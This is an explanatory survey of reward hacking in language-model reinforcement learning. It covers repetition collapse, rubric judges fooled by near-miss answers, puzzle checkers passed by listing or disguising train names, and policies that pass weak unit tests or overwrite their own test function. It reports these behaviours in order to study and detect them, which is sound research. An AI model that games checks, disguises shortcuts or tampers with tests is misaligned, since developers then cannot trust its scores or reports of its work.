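*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how misleading a small sample can be. It reports ten answers from each model to a question about fantasy and adventure, and no model mentioned a goblin in more than one. In another test, which asked for a single word beginning with "g", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times in ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. This reverses the trend in real ChatGPT conversations, where each of these models used the word more than the one before.

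Another option is to check how probable the new answers are under the starting model. This should catch strings of unrelated technical terms, which a normal language model would rarely write, but it can fail completely on repetitive loops. Cui and colleagues found that the collapsed student's answers were still highly probable under the original student.

### When the signs mislead

Repetition can come from unstable training, even when it earns no extra reward. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) warn in *MiroMind-M1* that reinforcement learning can collapse suddenly when a model starts producing a narrow range of outputs. They link the risk to omitting the KL penalty, which developers often drop to allow longer reasoning.

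The reward curve helps tell the two problems apart. In one run by Fu and colleagues, the reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, the usual pattern of reward hacking. The reward then dropped to about 1.7 and the win rate ended at 40%, so the policy was doing poorly even by the reward model's standard. The five-step collapse that Cheng and colleagues saw looks more like this second phase, since its rewards fell along with its accuracy. Accepted errors may have started the collapse, but the broken text that followed didn't raise the reward.

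A favourite word may also do little harm. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a word count would have flagged "Certainly" and "python" equally, though only "python" destroyed the policy's ability to do arithmetic. Some hacks, such as padding that leaves word counts unchanged, don't show up in these measures at all.

Developers can subtract a penalty for repetition from the reward, but its size and definition matter. Li and colleagues subtract the share of an answer's tokens that lie inside a repeating loop. If a 10,000-token answer starts looping after 4,000 tokens and never stops, the penalty is 0.6. If that answer is correct, it earns 0.4 instead of 1, still more than the 0 for a wrong answer without a loop. Training was steadier with this penalty than without it.

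*Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a harsher rule. An answer loses 3 points if it repeats a character at least 50 times or a word at least 20 times, presumably in a row, since almost any long answer uses "the" 20 times. A correct answer gains at most 1 point, so being right can't make up for the penalty. However, the rule doesn't penalize a word repeated 19 times or a long sentence repeated many times.

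When a penalty makes one pattern less rewarding, the policy moves to whatever else earns a reward. Egashira and colleagues changed an otherwise accurate verifier to reject correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The policy stopped using the mark and learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a correct verifier, because it could then earn a reward only by giving correct answers in another format. When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding exact repetition, the policy switched to repetition in different words, which was still rewarded.

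## Rubric graders checked by a panel of judges kept out of training

A question such as how to treat a burn has no single correct answer for a verifier to check against, but people can list what a good answer should contain. A *rubric* is such a list, written for one prompt, with a weight for each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and science questions, using an LLM judge to score answers against rubrics. Their best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than models trained on a judge's single overall rating.

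A policy can exploit this reward by writing text that the judge wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, examines both. Three judges that played no part in training scored the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

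### From a checklist to a reward

For each criterion, the judge decides whether it holds (*g* = 1) or not (*g* = 0). With *w* as the criterion's weight, the reward is:

reward = (Σ *w* × *g* over positive weights + Σ |*w*| × (1 − *g*) over negative weights) / Σ |*w*|

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer earns those points by avoiding it. The reward is always between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for a question about a minor burn, with verdicts on a policy's answers at two successive checkpoints.

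| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before | Training judge, now | Panel judges who say yes now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 4 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Says which burns need a doctor, and why | 3 | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Recommends a clean, non-stick dressing | 2 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Recommends butter or ice | −1 | No | No | 0 of 3 |

The training judge gives the first answer a reward of (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3 and the new one (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 1. The panel's reward uses the same formula but requires all three judges to agree, so the panel gives the new answer only 0.3.

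### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel was GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. All the judges used the same rubrics and grading instructions, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward comes from differences between the judges.

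The researchers had first compared possible training judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

Developers often choose weak judges because they cost less. With 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data, the medical run needs about a million gradings. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, its held-out judge, costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

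### The exploitation rate

Some of the training judge's errors are there from the start, before the policy has learned anything. To measure what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge accepts now but rejected at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

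In the burn example, the first two criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 7. All three panel judges reject the first, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/7, or 57%. The panel disagrees about the second, so it doesn't count as exploitation. The researchers therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, though that assumes the panel's unanimous rejections are correct.

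Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter one.

The starting rate is high, even though GPT-4o-mini agrees with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, because the untrained model met only about a quarter of the criteria according to the panel. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. Out of 100 criteria, it would correctly accept about 18 and wrongly accept about 10, so more than a third of its acceptances would be wrong before training began.

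The rate can rise because real progress has slowed, even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any faster. Suppose 39 of 100 newly credited points are wrong at first, and later 39 of 60 are. The rate rises from 39% to 65% only because the number of right points has fallen from 61 to 21. The rewards show that progress did at least stall. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

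HealthBench scores followed a similar course. A different judge, GPT-4.1, assigns these scores using rubrics written by physicians. In training with the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text reports a 25% loss, but the loss calculated from its table is 19%.) In training with the strong judge, the score peaked at 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

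Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested it on the hardest HealthBench questions. The score from the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. They point out that a held-out judge that was always too strict by the same amount would lower the whole curve but couldn't make it turn downward.

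As a remedy, they also tested leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. In science, the held-out score still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points with about half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

### Three ways to get credit for an unmet criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples here use the burn rubric.

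| Type of failure | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It says to cool the burn under running water but gives no time |
| The judge fills in something the answer never states | 34.6% | It says which burns need a doctor but not why |
| The judge accepts something related but different | 29.4% | It recommends an ordinary sticking plaster as the dressing |

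The first type occurred even though the judge had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the problem lies in rubric grading generally and not in one model's blind spots. But they had told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each error, so two judges with gaps in different areas of medicine could look alike in this analysis.

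These answers are near misses, unlike the empty answers that fooled some answer-checking judges. An experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggests why a policy might learn them easily. They added a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. Policies tended to exploit a feature earlier if it had appeared more often in successful answers at the start of training, so rewarding good answers probably helped spread it. A near miss shares much with a successful answer and might spread in the same way, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

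### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint isn't always practical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also measured a *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes normally with how it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
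2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when it can see the rubric. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

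This works as a measure of progress because the panel gives high scores to answers written with the rubric. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 on medical prompts when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that the policy reached without it under the weak judge. Scores with the rubric stayed high throughout training. A policy moves toward such answers if it learns to meet the criteria, but not necessarily if it learns to write answers that only come close to meeting them.

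Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. Under the weak judge, the training reward gave no such sign of when to stop training. The gap also didn't simply track length, since answers grew most under the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, but in those runs the gap stopped closing.

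Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, turned the same idea into a training method by training a model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that could see the rubric. Medical scores rose by an average of 6.1 points and science scores by 4.9, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Because the method uses no judge during training, the model can't learn to exploit a judge's errors, but any flaws in the rubric remain.

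The self-internalization gap has the same limitation. It kept narrowing until the end of both runs with the strong judge, but judges who didn't see the rubric thought those runs had made the answers worse.

### When the rubric leaves too much out

For this comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the final policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

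| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal comes from what the researchers asked them to judge. However, the instructions without the rubric listed conciseness as a quality to score and said that a long answer with several errors should rank below a shorter, fully accurate one. This probably helped the untrained model, whose answers were about a third as long.

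The researchers trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. This may be because it's much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could go wrong.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added 13.4 points to the rubric score and the second subtracted 0.2. The policy's answers could therefore get worse on the absence criteria with almost no loss of score. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share of criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

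Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mostly because it wrote more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rubrics with more absence criteria would prevent the decline.

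The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. When the judges rated the policy's answers to these prompts without the rubric, their overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The policy's HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points between the start and end of training, but HealthBench can also favor longer answers, and the average answer grew by 1,377 characters. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts a fixed amount for every character above 2,000. At the rate used for HealthBench Professional, a newer version of the benchmark, the correction would subtract 4.0 points for the extra length. At the rate used for HealthBench Hard, it would subtract 10.8 points, more than the policy gained. Neither rate was set for the full HealthBench, so this is only a rough check.

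Overall quality still fell less under the stronger judge. GPT-5.4, rating without the rubric, found a drop in medicine of 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and attributes part of it to adding up the criteria, which lets easy points make up for missing the most important criterion. An answer to the burn question can earn 0.6 without mentioning cooling the burn. The researchers tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

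They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When they grouped the training criteria and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the held-out score ended at 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Halving the maximum answer length brought the held-out score only to 27.1.

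### How far a panel can stand in for the truth

Because all of these measurements depend on the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues checked it by having its members grade answers that medical and science experts had already marked, with about 3,200 pass or fail labels in each subject. They measured agreement with the experts using *macro-F1*, which combines precision and recall separately for passes and fails, then averages the two.

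| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the judge and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore have been correct. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because it agreed less with the experts and the share of its credits that the panel rejected kept growing.

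Experts aren't a perfect standard either. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Many near misses are presumably borderline, so even a large team of physicians might not settle them all.

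Using three judges from different companies also adds less information than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using 100 human labels per question. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

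The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Three judges with the same correlation would provide about as much as 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Kohli used older models and questions that were easier than grading medical advice, so the figures may not apply to the Scale AI panel.

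Judges without a rubric can disagree even more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from an untrained model and a policy trained on science rubrics. Leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. The three judges at Scale AI at least agreed on the direction of the change in medicine.

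A policy may also learn to write answers that fool judges it never trained against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy whose bad answers got high scores from both a held-out judge and the judge of a separate benchmark. The comparison with experts at Scale AI can't rule this out, because it used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against these rubrics. Having experts grade a sample of the policy's answers from late in training would test whether the policy has learned to fool the panel.

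## Logic puzzles re-scored after the objects are renamed

When the answer is a logical rule, a short program can replace a panel of judges as the held-out scorer. The program renames the objects in the puzzle and checks the same answer again. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) call this *isomorphic perturbation testing* and use it on puzzles about trains.

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each puzzle lists facts about some trains, such as the color and length of their cars. Half the trains are eastbound and half westbound, and the model has to state a rule that separates them. The benchmark has twenty levels, ranging from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five conditions.

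### Two answers to one puzzle

Suppose there are only two trains. The eastbound one, train0, has a red car called car0, and the westbound one, train1, has a blue car called car1. Models answer in Prolog, a programming language for logic, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Here are two possible answers:

- Rule: `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`
- List: `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

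Under the rule, any train with a red car is eastbound, while the list only repeats the trains' labels. A checker that tests only the labels passes both, because both sort the two trains correctly. Comparing the answer's text with the hidden rule wouldn't work well either, since a correct rule can be written in many ways.

Now rename train0 to t1, car0 to c1, train1 to t2 and car1 to c2, and leave the colors alone.

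| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Passes | Passes, because t1 has a red car and t2 doesn't |
| List | Passes | Fails, because nothing in it makes t1 eastbound |

To state the test formally, let *B* be the facts about the trains, *E*⁺ the statements that the eastbound trains are eastbound, and *E*⁻ the same statements about the westbound trains. An answer *H* passes if *B* and *H* together imply everything in *E*⁺ and nothing in *E*⁻. Let Φ be a one-to-one renaming of the trains and cars that leaves attributes such as "red" unchanged. Then *H* is a shortcut if

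*H* passes on (*B*, *E*⁺, *E*⁻) but fails on (Φ(*B*), Φ(*E*⁺), Φ(*E*⁻))

A rule that doesn't mention any train or car by name can't be flagged by mistake, because any reasoning that works with the old names also works with the new ones.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies with related inputs, points out that such checks are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. An answer could replace each train's name with a description, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car with two wheels, or a long blue car with a railing", and pass both checks even though it still lists the trains one by one.

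In the 2025 paper, Helff and colleagues found that a fifth of the models' answers contained at least eight conditions, and that 14% of these long answers were correct by the benchmark's standard. Some of them may have been lists of descriptions, though a long answer can also be a good rule stated clumsily.

Testing answers on new trains would expose many such lists, but it would also reject some honest answers, because several rules can fit the trains in the puzzle. In the two-train example, "has no blue car" fits as well as "has a red car" does.

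### Results for 1,000 puzzles

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers, and checked one answer per puzzle both ways. They found no shortcuts from the models that they classed as trained without RLVR, which were OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the chat version of GPT-5 and Mistral's Ministral models. GPT-5-mini gave 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. (The counts in the paper's table add up to 83 for GPT-5-mini at high effort, and to 41 and 459 for the two halves.)

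GPT-5-nano produced 368 of these shortcuts, so the totals mostly reflect one small model. Without it, the shortcuts are still concentrated in the harder levels, with 128 there and 4 in the easier levels.

The next table covers the hardest tier. Its last column counts both shortcuts and correct rules, which is the score a label-only checker would have reported.

| Model | Correct rules | Shortcuts, out of 250 | Label-only score |
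|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 14% | 0 | 14% |

With that checker, GPT-5-nano would have beaten GPT-5 by 27 points on the hardest tier of puzzles. The 2025 paper's scores don't seem to have this flaw, since GPT-5-nano gets 2% on that tier in the paper.

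Like the empty answers that fooled LLM judges, a list helps a model only where honest attempts often fail. This is why the shortcuts appear mostly in the hard levels.

The reason GPT-5-mini gave more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer is less clear, especially as it also solved more puzzles. At medium effort it found no correct rule for about 193 of the hardest puzzles and gave a shortcut for 9% of those. At high effort it failed on about 140 and gave a shortcut for 42% of them. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of the extra computation to find ways around the checker. It may also be that a model that reasons for longer tests its own rules against the labels, finds that they fail, and falls back on the one answer that fits.

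*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a similar explanation for science questions. If only the final answer earns a reward, guessing an answer and checking it always beats giving up. The paper presents this as a conjecture and doesn't test it by training a model.

More reasoning doesn't always lead to more shortcuts. The researchers' group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, AIML-TUDA, maintains the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, produced 4 shortcuts at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. GPT-5-nano produced 70, 368 and 325 at the same levels.

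### Open lists, disguised lists and the instructions

The shortcuts took two forms. In the first, the model listed the eastbound trains instead of stating a rule. For one puzzle, GPT-5-mini answered with ten statements, from `eastbound(train0)` to `eastbound(train9)`. Prolog treats any statement it can't derive as false, so the model didn't need to list the westbound trains.

In the second form, the answer looks like a rule. GPT-5 gave one that began `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1)` and continued with more cars, separated by semicolons, which mean "or". Each car belongs to only one train, so naming a car identifies its train.

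Helff and colleagues read this second form as a sign that training may push models to conceal their shortcuts. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was just following the required format. The benchmark's prompt specifies a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.`, and an answer made of car names fits that form.

An open list breaks the prompt's instructions because it isn't a rule of the requested form. It is less clear whether a disguised list does. The prompt limits the model to the listed predicates, such as `has_car`, and sets the shortest correct rule as the goal, but it doesn't forbid naming a particular car. With 16 eastbound trains, a disguised list is far longer than the hidden rule. With only one, `has_car(T,car0_1)` is a single condition, while the rule about red cars needs two, so on the easiest puzzles the shortcut is arguably the better answer to the literal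 request.

Yet on easy puzzles the models almost never listed objects by name. They wrote general rules, which suggests that they understood what the researchers wanted and turned to lists when they couldn't find a rule. A prompt that explicitly ruled out names would test this better.

### Training with each checker

To find out whether a weak checker causes shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on SLR-Bench puzzles. They used the Olmo 3 developers' published RLVR recipe. The only difference was that one copy's reward came from the label check and the other's from the renamed check. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and the maximum reward was 10. They recorded both scores in both runs.

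In the run with the label check, the two scores were nearly equal until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the renamed score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If each answer earned either 0 or 10, more than a third of the answers were shortcuts by then. In the run with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

The runs differed only in their reward, so this is good evidence that the label-only reward taught the model to use shortcuts. The model also found these shortcuts on its own, whereas Moya and colleagues planted the one in their digit task.

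The clean result in the other run is less surprising, because a list of names gets no reward under the renamed check, so training wouldn't reinforce it. That run also had no held-out scorer. The renamed check supplied the reward, and the label check is weaker, so neither would have detected a list of descriptions. A gap near zero shows that the policy wasn't relying on names, though it may have been overfitting in other ways.

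Each checker had only one run, so with other random seeds the gap might open earlier, later or not at all within 500 steps. The researchers also caution that larger models may behave differently.

A developer who uses the renamed check as a reward should choose the new names at random, because if train0 always became t1, a policy could in principle pass both checks by listing both names. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, an online version of the test, the SLR-Bench dataset now includes both checkers, so a developer can train with one and compare it with the other.

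### Does RLVR explain the difference between models?

Helff and colleagues compared existing models and concluded that only those trained with RLVR take shortcuts. That comparison has several weaknesses, and the controlled runs support a narrower claim, that RLVR with a label-only checker can produce shortcuts.

The two groups differ in much more than RLVR. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are older than GPT-5 and don't write long chains of reasoning before answering. GPT-4o used about 0.3 million tokens on the whole benchmark, while GPT-5-nano used 6.2 million. OpenAI doesn't publish its full training methods, and the paper marks its labels for these models as presumed.

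*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's technical report, states that the company trained the reasoning versions of these models with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Only the instruction-following versions skipped that stage. Helff and colleagues label the Ministral models they tested as reasoning models without RLVR. If they tested the reasoning versions, the label is wrong, and these models are examples of RLVR without shortcuts. If they tested the instruction-following versions, the comparison loses its reasoning models without RLVR. Also, only 47% to 61% of the Ministral answers were valid Prolog, and an invalid answer can't count as a shortcut.

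RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Two Olmo 3 models trained with it gave none. The closest comparison among released models is between the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. According to Helff and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 had the same setup but longer RLVR training, and it gave 13 shortcuts where Olmo 3 gave none. That fits their account, but Olmo 3.1 also solved fewer of the basic puzzles (81% compared with 99%), so its behavior had changed in other ways too.

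Of the 1,143 shortcuts recorded on the leaderboard, 1,111 came from OpenAI models, including GPT-OSS. Thirty of the 56 entries had none. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and recent reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which found correct rules for 54% of the hardest puzzles. Whether a model takes shortcuts probably depends on which tasks and checkers its developer used in training, but outsiders can't confirm this for closed models.

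The models received no reward for their answers in this test, so a shortcut may be a habit from training or something the model improvised when it couldn't solve the puzzle. Only the training runs show reward hacking directly. All the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether models take similar shortcuts in mathematical or causal reasoning.

### Which tasks allow this kind of check

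Software engineers use a broader version of this idea, called *metamorphic testing*, when they don't know the correct output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that they check whether the outputs for related inputs are related as expected. For example, replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change whether a program classifies a review as positive.

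Testing a system on renamed objects usually means running it again on the changed input. *ALBI* (2026) includes logic tasks that replace meaningful predicate names with abstract labels such as p0 and p1, and the system has to find a rule again. This can show whether a model relies on familiar words, but a language model's second answer may also differ by chance. Re-scoring the same answer avoids this problem and gives every rollout its own score, so the method can be used in training.

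Re-scoring requires an answer that a program can apply to another case, such as a logical formula. In *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), for example, a program runs one formula on every object in several small structures.

The developer also has to know how the change should affect a correct answer. If a language model writes a mathematical model of a delivery problem, doubling every cost should double the lowest total cost. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimization as a rare field where many such relationships can be proved. In most other software, testers have to guess them or infer them from data, so a failed check may mean the relationship was wrong.

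A bare numerical answer can't be re-scored by renaming. If the answer to a word problem is 12, renaming the people leaves 12 correct, whether the model worked it out or guessed. Changing the quantities makes 12 wrong, even if the original reasoning was sound, so the developer would have to give the model the changed problem.

Renaming works less well for medical advice and essays. If a developer changed a patient's name, padding, self-praise and near misses on a rubric would earn the same credit, because they don't depend on the name. The change has to affect whatever the shortcut relies on. Computer programs are better suited to this kind of test, because a developer can run them on new inputs to catch wrong programs that pass weak unit tests, provided the correct outputs are known.

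## Code rewarded by tests: weak tests and overwritten tests

When a policy writes code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, each checking the program's output for one input. A wrong program can pass because the tests miss its bug or because the policy has tampered with them. In experiments, small models trained on weak tests ended up about as good as models trained on strong ones, but a small model that could replace its own test function learned to do that instead of solving the problems.

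### Three tests or a hundred

MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used both sets of tests to measure how weak tests affect training. Zhang trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems. Half the runs used the original tests for reward, and half used only the extra tests. Both groups used the same five seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 held-out problems.

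The table shows how the answers did during training. The 58.8% is the sum of the two figures below it.

| | Rewarded by original tests | Rewarded by extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that earned the reward | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| Earned it and passed the extra tests | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Earned it but failed the extra tests (accepted errors) | 8.8% | 0%, by definition |

The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and accepted errors account for nearly all of that. (In one passage, Zhang gives 8.82% as their share of the rewarded answers, but the counts add up only if it is their share of all answers. They made up about 15% of the rewarded ones.)

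On the held-out problems, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained without them. Before the experiment, Zhang had decided that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptably small. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 0.75 points, well within that margin.

But both kinds of training raised scores only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out problems from MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on those from a second benchmark, HumanEval+, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss for these models, but not one that is significant relative to the small gain from such a short run.

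An answer that fails the extra tests isn't always wrong, because those tests contain mistakes too. Zhang applied written rules to all 2,821 accepted errors and judged 1,342 of them, or 47.57%, to be truly wrong code. The other cases included extra tests that rejected correct code, used inputs the problem didn't allow, or ran out of time. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, and it was 68.84% before Zhang revised the rules. The average share of truly wrong code per problem was higher, at 81%, because a few problems caused most of the false alarms.

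### Finding the weak tests before training

Zhang also tried to predict which problems would reward wrong code. Before training, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and Zhang ran both sets of tests on them. A problem's *leakiness* is the share of answers passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten answers pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 40%.

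This audit's results closely matched what happened in training. Across 216 problems, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded answers that were accepted errors, and 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty. Accepted errors made up 45.9% of rewarded answers on the 77 problems the audit had flagged, and 2.1% on the rest.

A developer could use the audit to decide which tests to repair first, since the 18 worst problems produced about half of the accepted errors. But sixteen answers are too few to reveal every weak test, and training later produced accepted errors on 74 problems that had looked clean in the audit.

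Zhang *preregistered* the main parts of the study, fixing the questions and analyses before seeing the data so that nobody could pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. The preregistered results include the small held-out difference, the audit's correlation with accepted errors, and the gap between flagged and clean problems. Zhang also registered a repeat of the whole design with two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The audit worked for both, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

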